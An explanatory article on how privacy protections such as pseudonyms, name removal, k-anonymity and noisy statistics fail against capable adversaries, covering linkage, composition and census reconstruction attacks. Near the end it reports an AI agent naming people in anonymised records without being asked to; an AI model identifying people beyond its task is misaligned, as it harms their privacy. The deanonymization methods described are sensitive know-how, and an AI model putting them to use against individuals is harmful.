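# Which privacy protections would survive an adversary far more capable than any human analyst

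## What does a privacy protection rely on, and what changes when the adversary improves?

A privacy protection is a measure that stops someone from learning facts about a person that the person, or whoever holds the data, wants to keep hidden from them. Hospitals delete names from patient records before sharing them with researchers. Statistical offices publish totals and withhold individual answers. People write online under invented names, and messaging apps encrypt messages. Security researchers call anyone who tries to learn the hidden facts an adversary. An adversary may be a stalker, an advertiser, a government or a piece of software, and researchers describe it by its data, skill, computing power and access. How strong a protection is depends on the adversary. Wagner and Eckhoff (2018) warn in *Technical Privacy Metrics*, a survey of more than eighty ways to measure privacy, that testing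 a protection against a weak adversary can lead to overestimating it.

A made-up username can hide a writer from some readers and not others, even when they all read the same text. A nurse who has commented on Reddit for years under one username might open a second account to complain about her hospital. Her neighbour may not recognise her from the complaint. A skilled investigator could look for other posts that mention the same ward and shifts, and after some hours might connect the complaint to her older account and then to her name. A large language model, a program trained on a large part of all public text, may make the connection from the complaint alone. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave such models single texts with no web access, list of candidates or writing samples. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right username for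 69% of comments by people with more than 500 posts in the previous year.

### How an adversary gets stronger

An adversary can improve by knowing more beforehand. Researchers call anything the adversary knows from outside the protected data auxiliary information, such as the neighbour's knowledge of the nurse's working hours, a second database, or the billions of pages in a model's training data. An adversary can also improve by inferring more from the same facts. Desai and colleagues varied how long a model reasoned before it answered, which helps to separate knowledge from inference. Between the lowest and the highest effort, Fable 5.2's accuracy rose only from 88% to 89% on Reddit users it rated very familiar, but from 8% to 38% on users it rated a little familiar. Better inference partly made up for thin knowledge, but it needed some knowledge to start from. Claude Opus 5.5, another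 Anthropic model, did not name the writer of any of 91 stories by authors unknown to it.

Computing power is a separate resource. It matters little for recognising a turn of phrase, but breaking a code may require trying an enormous number of possibilities. Theorists therefore distinguish efficient adversaries, who can run only algorithms that finish in a reasonable time, from unbounded ones.

An adversary can also become more dangerous without becoming cleverer, if each target costs less to investigate. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, built a program that reads a pseudonymous profile, searches the web and proposes a real name, for $1 to $4 per profile. They stress that the program relies on the same clues a skilled investigator would recognise. But it invalidates what they call "practical obscurity", the assumption that unmasking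 people is possible in theory but too expensive to do broadly. Nobody would pay an investigator to spend several hours on each of a million accounts, but the program could process them all for $1 million to $4 million, which a company or a police force could afford.

A privacy protection also relies on limits to the adversary's access. An adversary who can only read what others publish is weaker than one who can alter messages in transit, run one of the servers or pick up an unlocked phone. Many attacks on well-protected data work by gaining access that the designers assumed the adversary would not have.

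### What protections assume

Which of these improvements matters depends on what the protection took for granted.

| The protection assumes that | Typical case | What undoes it |
|---|---|---|
| looking closely costs too much | a pseudonym; a face in hours of video | cheaper or better inference |
| the adversary lacks some other data | records without names | an overlapping dataset |
| a mathematical problem is too hard to solve in time | most encryption | a new algorithm, or far more computing power |
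| nothing about the adversary's mind, because the visible data does not contain the secret | a number deleted from every copy of a file | access to the secret somewhere else |

Differential privacy, which adds measured random noise to published results, is close to the bottom row, but it lets a small, bounded amount of information through.

The distinction between the bottom two rows dates to 1949, when Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* separated "theoretical secrecy", against an enemy with unlimited time and manpower, from "practical secrecy", which depends on how much labour a solution takes. *Gaming Security by Obscurity* (Pavlovic, 2011) says that Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman then founded modern cryptography on the observation that real attackers have limited computing power. But cryptographers still assume that the attacker has unlimited ingenuity, and treat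 them as an "omnipotent programmer" who will find any workable attack that exists.

Some security systems rely on people not having discovered an attack that must exist. A hash function condenses a file of any length into a short fingerprint, and many systems depend on nobody finding two files with the same fingerprint. There are more files than fingerprints, so such pairs must exist, and so must a very short program that prints one of them, but no one knows how to write it. *Formalizing Human Ignorance* (Rogaway, 2007) concludes that calling a hash function secure can only mean that no efficient attack is "known to man". The paper shows how cryptographers can reason rigorously from that premise, but the premise covers only what people have discovered. An adversary that discovers more than people do could find an attack they have missed.

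Even the bottom row of the table assumes something about the world. In *The ultimate physical limits of privacy*, the computer scientist Aaronson points out that a security guarantee is only as good as its assumptions, one of which is that the attacker will not break into the house with an axe. He also discusses a letter burned to ash, whose text no foreseeable technology could recover. Yet the microscopic laws of physics are reversible, so the information persists in principle, spread through the smoke, ash and radiation. Strictly speaking, the burned letter therefore belongs in the top row, although recovering its text would take an unimaginable amount of effort.

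### Identification in bits

The information an adversary needs to single out one person is usually measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so each bit halves the number of candidates. Since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion, 33 bits are enough to single out one person among 8 billion.

A primer by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, gives a formula for how much any fact helps identify a person. If the fact is true of a randomly chosen person with probability p, learning it supplies −log₂ p bits of information. A birthday without the year is true of one person in 365, so it supplies 8.51 bits. The amount depends on the answer as well as the question. In 2007 the Beverly Hills postcode 90210 had 21,733 residents, and learning that someone lived there supplied 18.21 bits relative to the world's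 population. A postcode in Louisville, Kentucky, with 452 residents supplied 23.81 bits.

Cook's *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* adds up the information that three attributes give about a person in the United States. A postcode supplies 13.8 bits on average and sex supplies 1. Adding the full date of birth brings the total to 29.7, so the date supplies 14.9, about what births spread evenly over 84 years would give. No single attribute identifies anyone, because in a country of roughly 340 million, sex leaves some 170 million candidates, an average postcode about 24,000 and a date of birth about 11,000. But singling out one American takes between 28 and 29 bits, and the three attributes together supply more than that.

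Adding up the bits from each attribute is valid only if the attributes are independent. EFF gives the example of a star sign, which provides 3.58 bits to someone who knows nothing else about the person and zero to someone who already knows their birthday. To someone who knows only that the person was born in December, learning "Capricorn" adds 1.63 bits. Sex and age are also slightly correlated, because women live longer. On average, correlated attributes together provide less information than the sum of their separate amounts, but for a particular person they can provide more. Learning that a 105-year-old is a man provides more than one bit, because few people of that age are men.

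The average number of bits a system discloses can also hide a large loss of privacy for one person. Low Entropy's *Entropy and Privacy Analysis* gives the example of 100 people split into a group of 99 and a group of one. Revealing everyone's group discloses an average of only 0.08 bits per person, but the person alone in the second group loses 6.64 bits, the full amount needed to identify one person among 100.

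Bits of identifying information measure only how much the set of candidates shrinks. To name the person, the adversary still needs a list that links the same attributes to names.

### The most that any adversary could learn

It is possible to say what a perfect analyst would conclude, and so to put a limit on all the others. The ideal adversary begins with a probability for every possible value of the secret. It multiplies each by the probability that this value would have produced what is visible, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. This is Bayes' rule:

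P(x | y) = P(y | x) · P(x) / P(y)

Here x is a possible secret and y is the visible data. Shannon treated these revised probabilities as the enemy's knowledge, and assumed the enemy also knows how the system works. His example is a cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another. With 50 letters of enciphered English, a single reading usually has a probability of nearly 1. With 15 letters, many readings remain plausible, and no amount of skill can determine which is correct, because the letters don't contain enough information.

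The general form of that limit is the data-processing inequality. Write H(X) for the uncertainty about a secret X, in bits, and H(X|Y) for the average uncertainty left after seeing Y. The difference, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), is the information that Y carries about X. If Z is the result of any analysis of Y alone, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

Tulsiani's lecture notes *Information and Coding Theory* (2025) give a short proof for the case where Z is a function of Y. Someone who has Y can work out Z, so having both is the same as having Y alone. Taking Y away and leaving only Z therefore cannot reduce the uncertainty about X. This means that analysis can extract information about X that is already in the data Y, but cannot add any.

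Suppose a form contains one handwritten digit, with all ten digits equally likely, so the secret is about 3.3 bits. A clerk replaces the digit with a solid black square in the file itself, so nothing remains underneath. The square looks the same whatever the digit was, so the mutual information I(X;Y) between the digit and the redacted form is zero, and an adversary of any ability will guess right one time in ten on average.

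Now suppose the clerk pixelates the digit, dividing the picture into blocks and filling each with its average shade. McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov (2016), in *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning*, trained a simple neural network on pixelated digits. When the blocks were so large that only four shades remained, the network still identified the digit correctly 52% of the time. With sixteen shades, it was correct 83% of the time. Fano's inequality, which converts error rates into a minimum amount of information, implies that the four shades carried at least 0.8 of the digit's 3.3 bits, and the sixteen at least 2.1. People who pixelate pictures have generally relied on the human eye seeing only a smudge, but the blocks still contain information that a more capable reader can use.

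The inequality holds only if the adversary works from Y alone. In an example from Tulsiani, X and Y are two independent coin flips, and a third value records whether they match. Y by itself reveals nothing about X, but anyone who has both Y and the third value can work out X exactly. Y must therefore include everything the adversary can see, including auxiliary information, and the limit on what can be learned about X rises whenever the adversary gains access to another dataset. A data holder cannot be sure that a release that is harmless today will stay harmless, because they cannot know what someone else will release next year.

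The limit also holds only on average, and a single case can go the other way. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (Soares, Alvim and Fernandes, 2025) describes a health database that answers a yes-or-no question and is wrong one time in three. An observer with no prior opinion who guesses whatever the database answers is right two times in three. The engineers then add a step that turns half of the yeses into noes, and the observer's average chance of guessing right falls to seven in twelve. But suppose the truth is no, the database wrongly produces yes, and the extra step changes it to no. An adversary who saw the intermediate answer would guess wrong, while one who saw the final answer would guess right, so the extra step happened to help the adversary.

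Shannon's measure assumes an observer with unlimited computing, which no real adversary has. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure for observers with limited computing. The same data can look random to one observer and full of structure to another who can compute more. The paper's extreme case is a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short secret seed into a long string. The string looks like noise to any realistic observer who lacks the seed, although an unlimited observer could find the seed by trying every possibility. The same is true of most encrypted messages and their keys. For pixelated faces and pseudonymous posts, nobody has measured how close the best current analysts come to what an unlimited observer could recover, so past failures to unmask someone are weak evidence that the next analyst will also fail.

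### Scoring an attack

Most attacks on privacy succeed only partly, so researchers score them by precision and recall. Precision is the share of the attacker's guesses that are right, and recall is the share of findable targets that the attacker finds. In one experiment, Lermen and colleagues took 338 users of the forum Hacker News whose real identities they knew, removed the direct identifiers from their profiles, and had a program try to identify them. It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly declined to guess about the rest. Precision was therefore 90% (226 of 251) and recall was 67% (226 of 338). The researchers note that these profiles were easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts.

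An attacker can usually raise precision, but lower recall, by guessing only when confident. Precision also depends on how many of the accounts examined belong to people on the attacker's list. Suppose an attacker examines 1,000 accounts, and only 10 belong to people on the list. The attack correctly matches 7 of the 10 and wrongly matches 2% of the other 990, or about 20 accounts. Recall is 70%, but only 7 of the 27 matches are correct, so precision is 26%.

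## Does removing names from records protect the people in them?

If a hospital deletes only the names from its patient records, an adversary can put them back with the help of a list that contains both names and some of the same facts. Researchers call this a linkage attack. Suppose a hospital releases these records:

| Postcode | Date of birth | Sex | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40117 | 3 May 1952 | F | breast cancer |
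| 40117 | 3 May 1952 | M | diabetes |
| 40118 | 19 Nov 1980 | M | depression |
| 40118 | 19 Nov 1980 | M | broken wrist |

The adversary also has the local voter roll:

| Name | Postcode | Date of birth | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth Adler | 40117 | 3 May 1952 | F |
| Tom Birch | 40118 | 19 Nov 1980 | M |
| Ian Cole | 40118 | 19 Nov 1980 | M |

The adversary first looks for columns that appear in both tables, which here are postcode, date of birth and sex. These are quasi-identifiers, attributes that identify people only in combination. For each voter, the adversary then looks for records with the same three values. Ruth Adler matches only the first record, and no other voter matches it, so she probably has breast cancer. Tom Birch and Ian Cole both match the last two records, so the adversary can't tell which of them has depression. The second record matches no voter, perhaps because the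 patient never registered to vote. The match with Ruth Adler could be wrong for a similar reason, since an unregistered woman with the same date of birth might live in her postcode.

In 1997 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney matched a voter list to hospital data released without names and found the medical record of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts. She later estimated that postcode, sex and date of birth single out about 87% of people in the United States, a figure that papers such as *AgentDoxx* (2026) still cite. This fits the earlier count of bits, in which the three attributes together supplied slightly more information than is needed to single out one American. The share of people they single out depends on how many live in the postcode. If births are spread evenly over 84 years, there are about 61,000 combinations of sex and date of birth. In a postcode with 10,000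 residents, the chance that a given resident's combination is unique is (1 − 1/61,000)^9,999, or 85%. With 24,000 residents, it is about two-thirds.

Data holders can remove more than names. *Considerations for Patient Privacy of Large Language Models in Health Care* summarises the Safe Harbor rule for US health data, under which a hospital deletes 18 kinds of identifier, including addresses and dates. But an adversary can use any remaining column that also appears somewhere with a name attached to help identify people.

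### Films and places

In October 2006, Netflix published 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. The records contained ratings and dates but nothing else about the subscribers. Netflix told customers that they probably couldn't reliably find even their own records. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that a stranger could reliably find a subscriber's records.

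Suppose someone has learned from chats at work roughly when a colleague watched eight films and what she thought of them. Narayanan and Shmatikov's algorithm scores every record by how well it agrees with those facts, giving more weight to agreement about an obscure film than about a popular one. It picks the highest-scoring record only if that score is well above the second highest, and otherwise reports no match. Even if two of the eight ratings were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to 14 days, the adversary could single out 99% of records. For 68% of records, two ratings were enough if the dates were right to within three days.

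A few facts are enough to identify a record because the expected number of wrong records that match them all falls exponentially as facts are added. Suppose the m known facts are a random selection from the target's record, and a wrong record agrees with each one with probability at most q. A wrong record then matches all m facts with probability at most q^m, so the expected number of false matches among N records is at most N·q^m. With q = 1/10, eight facts and 480,189 records, this bound is about 0.005. Doubling the number of subscribers would double the bound, but one more fact would cut it to a tenth.

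Narayanan and Shmatikov tried to attach names to the Netflix records using IMDb, a website where people rate films publicly, often under their real names. They tested only a few dozen IMDb users and matched two. The best-matching Netflix record scored 28 standard deviations above the runner-up for one user and 15 for the other, while for nearly everyone else the gap was no more than 2. One of the two had rated films on Netflix that strongly hinted at his politics and religion, which his public ratings did not. The researchers could not confirm the matches, and the sample was too small to show how many subscribers an adversary could have named.

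Location records are just as distinctive. OODA Loop's *unique in the crowd the privacy bounds of human mobility* (2013) reprints a summary of a study by de Montjoye and colleagues, who examined the movements of one and a half million people over fifteen months. The data gave each person's position every hour, to the nearest phone antenna. Four places and times were enough to single out 95% of people. Making the data coarser helped little, because uniqueness fell only with about the tenth root of the resolution. If that relationship held exactly, making the data ten times coarser would reduce uniqueness by about a fifth.

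A larger population doesn't help much either. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* estimates that four location points would still single out at least 73% of people in a population of 20 million, and five points at least 90%. The estimate extrapolates from data on up to a million people and assumes that people move independently of one another. To identify someone, the adversary must still link a few of these points to a name, for example through dated holiday photographs.

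### Hiding each person in a group

In 1998 Pierangela Samarati and Sweeney proposed a defence called k-anonymity. A table is k-anonymous if every record shares its quasi-identifiers with at least k − 1 others. The data holder achieves this by generalising values, for example by replacing an exact age with a ten-year range or dropping the last digits of a postcode. In the invented example below, hospital A's release is 3-anonymous and hospital B's is 4-anonymous.

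| Release | Postcode | Age | Conditions of the people in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 4011* | 20–29 | HIV, asthma, flu |
| Hospital A | 4011* | 30–39 | cancer, cancer, cancer |
| Hospital B | 401** | under 35 | HIV, diabetes, epilepsy, ulcer |

The second group hides which record belongs to whom, but reveals that every patient in it has cancer. To prevent this, researchers added a requirement called ℓ-diversity, under which each group must contain a variety of sensitive values. In one version, the entropy of the values in a group must be at least log ℓ, so a group with ℓ equally common diagnoses exactly meets this minimum.

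Hospital A's first group passes with ℓ = 3, but background knowledge can still reveal a patient's diagnosis. Suppose Alice is 28, lives in postcode 40117, and has been to hospital A. Her employer knows she has been ill for months, which rules out flu, and has never had trouble breathing, which rules out asthma. The employer can therefore infer that she has HIV.

If Alice also went to hospital B with the same illness, an employer who knows nothing about her symptoms can reach the same conclusion, because HIV is the only condition in both of her groups. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) calls this a composition attack. Each hospital met its own standard, and neither could have prevented the disclosure without knowing what the other would publish.

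Ganta and colleagues measured how much an attacker could learn by comparing two anonymized releases, using two census databases with occupation as the secret. From each database they drew two samples with 5,000 people in common, and made each sample 5-anonymous separately. Comparing the samples revealed the exact occupation of about 12% of the shared people in one database, which had 14 occupations, and about 60% in the other, which had 247. In the second database, the attack narrowed the possibilities to four or fewer occupations for about 95% of the shared people. Larger groups reduced these disclosures. Releases that satisfied ℓ-diversity also revealed less to the attacker, but they were less detailed. In the second database, with k = 10, requiring ℓ = 5 raised the average group size from 45 people to about 450.

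### Undoing the generalisation

*Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* (Cohen, 2022) describes an attack on k-anonymity that needs neither a second release nor any facts about particular people. Data holders generalise as little as they can to keep their data useful, and an adversary can exploit that. Suppose three patients each took four tests, and a hospital can print "normal", "abnormal" or "any" for each result. To make the table 3-anonymous, the hospital must print the same row for all three patients.

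| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 (secret) | normal | normal | normal | normal |
| Patient 2 (secret) | normal | normal | normal | normal |
| Patient 3 (secret) | normal | abnormal | normal | abnormal |
| Published three times | normal | any | normal | any |

If all three patients had been normal on test 2, the hospital would have printed "normal", so the word "any" shows that their results differed. Suppose the adversary knows that most patients' results are nearly always normal, and that those of a chronically ill minority are abnormal about half the time. Then one ill patient most likely caused both "any" entries. The adversary can write out two normal rows and one row with abnormal results on tests 2 and 4, which undoes the 3-anonymity. Cohen calls this downcoding. The reconstruction is a good guess with only four tests, but with many more it becomes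 nearly certain, and the ill patient's pattern of results becomes distinctive enough to single them out.

Cohen proved that for some data clustered in roughly this way, the attack works against every method that generalises along a fixed hierarchy and no more than necessary. With near certainty, the adversary can narrow at least three-eighths of the attributes in a constant fraction of the records. The attack works even if the data holder treats every attribute as a quasi-identifier, and ℓ-diversity doesn't prevent it. Cohen did not test it on real anonymisation software, and knew of no package that guarantees to generalise as little as possible, so many real tables may be safe from it. But k-anonymity was already 24 years old when Cohen showed that the published rows could reveal this much, and a more capable analyst may find other attacks.

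### Whether a match is right

Some statisticians and companies argue that an adversary can never be sure of a match, because published data usually cover only a sample of the population. *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) gives the example of an insurer that publishes the records of 1,000 of its 100,000 Californian customers. John Doe's employer finds exactly one record that fits him. The insurer replies that the record could belong to any of the 99,000 customers it left out.

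They calculate how likely that is. Their model learns from the sample how common each attribute is and which ones tend to go together. From this it estimates the probability p that a random person has the same combination as Doe. In a population of n people, his record is unique with probability (1 − p)^(n−1), as in the postcode calculation above. They tested the model on US census data after training it on 1% samples. Of the records it rated more than 95% likely to be unique, about 5% were not. They also estimate that 15 demographic attributes would make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique.

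For Governor Weld, the model gives a 58% chance that his combination of postcode, sex and date of birth was unique. The chance that Sweeney had the right record was higher, at 77%, because a guess between two people who share those details is still right half the time. If the record had also mentioned his five children, the chance of a correct match would have been 99.8%. So sampling leaves some doubt when the adversary has three facts, but very little when it has many. An adversary can also use the model to discard doubtful matches.

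### What a better adversary gains

An attack that identifies people among a few hundred may fail among millions, because more of them share the attributes the adversary knows. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) presents a way to predict how quickly the attack's accuracy falls as the population grows. The paper defines correctness, κ(n), as the share of people an adversary identifies correctly among n candidates. If four people share the same known attributes, a guess among them is right one time in four. Each group of matching people therefore yields one correct identification on average, so κ is the number of distinct groups divided by n.

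Their law predicts κ from h, the average information about each person in bits, and γ, which describes how heavy the tail of rare attributes is. When γ is high, some people share their attributes with a large crowd while many others have very rare ones. By this law, a technique that is right 99% of the time among 100 people and 80% among 1,000 should be right about 21% of the time among 10,000. When the researchers predicted results for populations ten times larger than those they had measured, the typical error was about 5 percentage points for exact matching of attributes and 10 for machine-learning techniques.

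A better adversary extracts more bits from the same data. For a world population of 7.53 billion, the law gives these shares of people correctly identified:

| Average information per person | Light tail (γ = 0) | Heavy tail (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 27 bits | 5% | 30% |
| 30 bits | 21% | 34% |
| 33 bits | 60% | 38% |
| 36 bits | 91% | 41% |
| 40 bits | 99% | 45% |

In theory, 33 bits of information are enough to single out anyone on Earth, but an adversary who has only an average of 33 bits per person falls well short of identifying everyone. If the distribution of bits across people has a light tail, nine extra bits take the adversary from identifying almost no one to identifying almost everyone. If it has a heavy tail, the same nine bits raise the share of people identified by only 11 percentage points, but a weak adversary already identifies nearly a third of people.

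Rocher and colleagues put γ at 1 for a face recognition system and at 0.33 for a 2010s-style method of recognising authors by their writing. They expected that identifying an author among all of a country's internet users would work only for a few people with unusual styles or topics. Judging by the table, this limit may not last, because a modest gain in information can make a large difference near the light-tailed end. This assumes that a better technique raises h without changing γ, which may not be true.

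Machine learning has already weakened one common protection for structured records. Some holders of electricity data replace each customer's pseudonym regularly so that nobody can follow a household over time. *Re-pseudonymization Strategies for Smart Meter Data Are Not Robust to Deep Learning* (2024) reports that neural networks could match customers' consumption from one week to the next despite the new pseudonyms. Accuracy fell by 20.3% as the pool grew from 1,000 to 10,000 customers, but by only 6.4% more as it doubled to 20,000.

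Newer systems also find the auxiliary information themselves. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) tested whether AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, could link anonymised records to public evidence. In one set of 20 cases, an agent running on Claude 4.5 named the right person in 16, though it had not been told to identify anyone. When the researchers did ask for names, GPT-5 got 19 right. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), Li showed that agents can also do this with free text, using them to link six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published work.

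More skill doesn't always help an adversary identify people in records without names. *Re-identification of individuals in genomic datasets using public face images* describes an attempt to match photographs to genomes by comparing visible traits with those the genes predict. The top match was seldom right. Using people's actual traits instead of reading them from the photographs improved the results only a little, so even a perfect reader of faces would have gained little. An adversary who could predict more traits from the genes might do better. Some health data identify people more directly. In *Spatially localized fMRI metrics as predictive and highly distinct state-independent fingerprints*, researchers used measures of local brain activity to recognise the same person in different scans with high accuracy.

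### The case for deleting names anyway

Defenders of these methods argue that there have been few real attacks, and that the famous ones targeted data nobody had properly protected. Netflix, for example, had not made its data k-anonymous. According to Cohen, they also say that re-identification takes rare expertise, and that trained specialists who follow official procedures can judge what outsiders are likely to know. *Measuring re-identification risk using a synthetic estimator to enable data sharing* presents a tool that simulates a population from the data and calculates how often an adversary's match would be right. This estimate is useful, but it depends on correctly guessing which attributes the adversary has.

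Cohen attacked a dataset that Harvard and MIT had published under the supervision of professors with expertise in privacy. It contained the records of 476,532 students on the universities' online learning platform, EdX. The universities had made the data 5-anonymous for each of 17 sets of attributes, but not for all of them combined, and the combination made 33,925 students unique. Cohen paid $119.95 for a month's subscription to LinkedIn, where people list the courses they have completed, and searched for 135 of the students by hand. Three matched, with an estimated confidence of 90–95%, and the EdX data revealed that each had failed to finish a course.

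Three out of 135 is a low yield, which supports the view that removing names and generalising the rest stops most casual attempts. But the yield was low mainly because many students had left out their age, sex or education, so few could be matched with confidence. Cohen also searched by hand, and the program built by Lermen and colleagues does that kind of work for a few dollars per profile.

The small number of attacks that defenders cite also reflects only the adversaries and auxiliary information that have existed so far. A hospital can stop sharing a file, but it can't recall the copies, and auxiliary information keeps accumulating. The person in the record can do little to prevent identification later. Narayanan and Shmatikov imagine a Netflix subscriber, Alice, whose viewing history someone has already linked to her name. If she takes a new online identity, "Ecila", she can never say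 much about the films she rated on Netflix, because anyone could use what she says to trace Ecila back to Alice.

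## Can published statistics and trained models reveal individual records?

A data holder who publishes only totals and averages to prevent linkage attacks can still reveal one person's record, and two averages can be enough. Suppose a firm reports that its ten employees earned $52,000 on average in March. Dana then leaves, nobody else's pay changes, and the firm reports an average of $50,000 for the remaining nine in April. The ten earned $520,000 in total and the nine earned $450,000, so Dana earned $70,000. Researchers call this a differencing attack. An outsider would have learned very little about Dana from either average alone. A rule against publishing averages for small groups wouldn't help much, because the same subtraction works on a firm of 10,000 if the averages are exact.

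### Solving for the records

Statistical offices publish many overlapping totals about the same people, and an adversary can sometimes combine them to recover whole records. This is reconstruction. Suppose a census office publishes these figures for a block, its smallest area, with three residents:

| Group | People | Mean age | Median age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 3 | 40 | 36 |
| Women | 2 | 30 | withheld |
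| Black residents | 2 | 48 | withheld |
| White residents | 1 | withheld | withheld |

The three ages add up to 120 and the women's ages add up to 60, so the man is 60. Neither woman can be older than 60, so the median of 36 is the older woman's age, and the younger woman is 24. The Black residents' ages add up to 96, and the only ages that give that total are 60 and 36. The block therefore contains a Black man of 60, a Black woman of 36 and a White woman of 24, although the office published no table that combined age, sex and race.

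Each published figure is a constraint that the true records must satisfy, and an adversary can use a standard solver to find records that satisfy all the constraints. If only one set of records fits, it must be the true one. But *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025), a sceptical review, stresses that many different databases may fit the same statistics. More computing power would let an adversary list them all, but identifying the real one would still require other information.

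### How much noise stops reconstruction

An office could also add small errors to the totals it publishes. In *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, Dinur and Nissim (2003) worked out how large the errors would have to be to protect individual records. Suppose a database holds one secret bit about each of n people, such as whether they have a certain disease. The adversary knows who is in the database and can ask how many people in any subset have the disease. Each answer is off by at most E.

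An adversary with unlimited computing power asks how many people are ill in each of the 2ⁿ subsets, then picks any list of secrets whose counts are all within E of the answers. That list is wrong about at most 4E people. Suppose it marked more than 2E ill people as healthy. Those people form a subset the adversary asked about, with a true count of more than 2E, but the list implies a count of zero. This is impossible, because both counts must be within E of the same answer and so can differ by at most 2E. The same argument limits the healthy people marked as ill to 2E. In a database of 1,000 people with errors of up to 50, the adversary would get at least 800 right.

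An efficient adversary asks about random subsets, the number of which grows roughly in proportion to n. It uses linear programming, a fast calculation, to find fractions between 0 and 1 for the secrets that fit the answers, then rounds each fraction to 0 or 1. It gets at most about a constant times E² secrets wrong, so the attack is useful only if E is well below √n, which is about 32 for 1,000 people and 1,000 for a million.

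*Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018) describes a similar attack on Diffix, a commercial system that adds noise to its answers to questions about a private database. The attack targeted 73 clients, and the noise had a standard deviation of 4, below √73 (about 8.5). In *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (2020), Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues say that, as far as they know, the attacks on Diffix were the first successful reconstruction from a commercial system designed to prevent it.

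When errors are larger than √n but still a small fraction of n, the unlimited adversary succeeds but the efficient one fails. Faster computers mostly won't close this gap, because the unlimited adversary also needs 2ⁿ answers. For only 100 people, that is about 10³⁰ counts, more than any office will publish.

Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues show that this limit is real. Suppose an office discards a random half of its records and doubles the counts from the rest. If it answers k questions, its errors are around √(n log k), which is not much more than √n for any realistic k. The answers contain nothing about the discarded half, so even an unlimited adversary can only guess those people's secrets, and will get about 75% of all secrets right if each secret is as random as a coin flip. Extra computing power helps when some answers are unreliable. An efficient adversary can reconstruct the data if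 at least 75% of the answers are accurate, while an unlimited one needs only 51%. But the number of statistics and their accuracy matter more than the adversary's computing power. Preventing reconstruction is also weak protection, since the office that discards half its records may still expose everyone in the other half.

### The 2010 US census

The US Census Bureau tested whether its published 2010 census statistics could be used to reconstruct individual records. It had swapped some households between places to protect unusual ones before publishing more than 150 billion statistics, many for single blocks. Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, used 34 of the 180 sets of tables to reconstruct each resident's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. A block in Yankton, South Dakota, had one resident, and three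 tables were enough to show that he was a non-Hispanic White man aged 25 to 29. The researchers used a solver to reconstruct the records for larger blocks.

They also used the solver to measure how much any two sets of records that fit the tables could differ. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one set of records fit. An outsider could work this out from the tables alone, and so know that the reconstruction exactly matched the file behind them. This holds when ages are put in 38 groups (single years up to 21, then mostly five-year bands), and some households in that file had already been swapped. Of all reconstructed records, 92% matched people's original answers with grouped ages, but only 47% did with exact ages.

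The researchers attached names to the reconstructed records by matching them on block, sex and age to two lists of named people. They counted a match as confirmed if the original census listed that person on that block with the same sex, age, race and ethnicity.

| List of names | People on the list | Matched | Confirmed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial data from around 2010 | 286.7 million | 57.9% | 23.9% | 41.2% |
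| Accurate list drawn from the census itself | 276.0 million | 97.0% | 75.5% | 77.9% |

Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, objected that the Bureau had not compared its results with guessing. In the version they examined, 46.48% of the reconstructed people matched someone on the block on exact age, sex, race and ethnicity. In their simulated blocks, a randomly chosen age and sex would match someone on the block 52.6% of the time. Giving everyone the most common race and ethnicity on the block would be right 77.8% of the time. Multiplying the two gives 40.9%, not far below the Bureau's result. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* makes a similar argument with real 2010 data.

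Muralidhar and Ruggles (2024), in *Escalation of Commitment*, report that only 17.4% of people are unique on their block by sex and age group. For everyone else, an attacker has to pick a name at random from several neighbours who fit equally well. They also point out that nobody has documented a real re-identification from the census tables.

The latest version of the Bureau's paper compares the attack with guessing and finds that, on average, the attack does little or no better, as the critics said. With the accurate list, guessing the block's most common race and ethnicity has a precision of 76.6%, against 77.9% for the attack. With the commercial list, guessing is more precise than the attack, at 45.9% against 41.2%.

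But the average includes many people whose answers anyone could guess. Abowd and colleagues give the example of Lincoln County, West Virginia, where 96.7% of residents identified as White alone in 2020. A stranger can be 96.7% confident that Jane Doe of Lincoln County is White, whether or not she filled in the form. The tables leak her census answers only if they let the stranger infer something that couldn't be inferred without her record.

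The researchers therefore looked at people who were unique on their block by sex and age group, and whose race or ethnicity differed from the most common one there. There were 3.4 million such people in the blocks where only one set of records fits the tables. With the accurate list, the attack made an inference about 2.4 million of them and was right 95% of the time. Guessing the most common answer was right 2.5% of the time, and guessing at random in proportion to the block's population was right 20% of the time. The attack therefore reveals what many people who differ from their neighbours told the census, though it adds little to a guess about people who resemble their neighbours.

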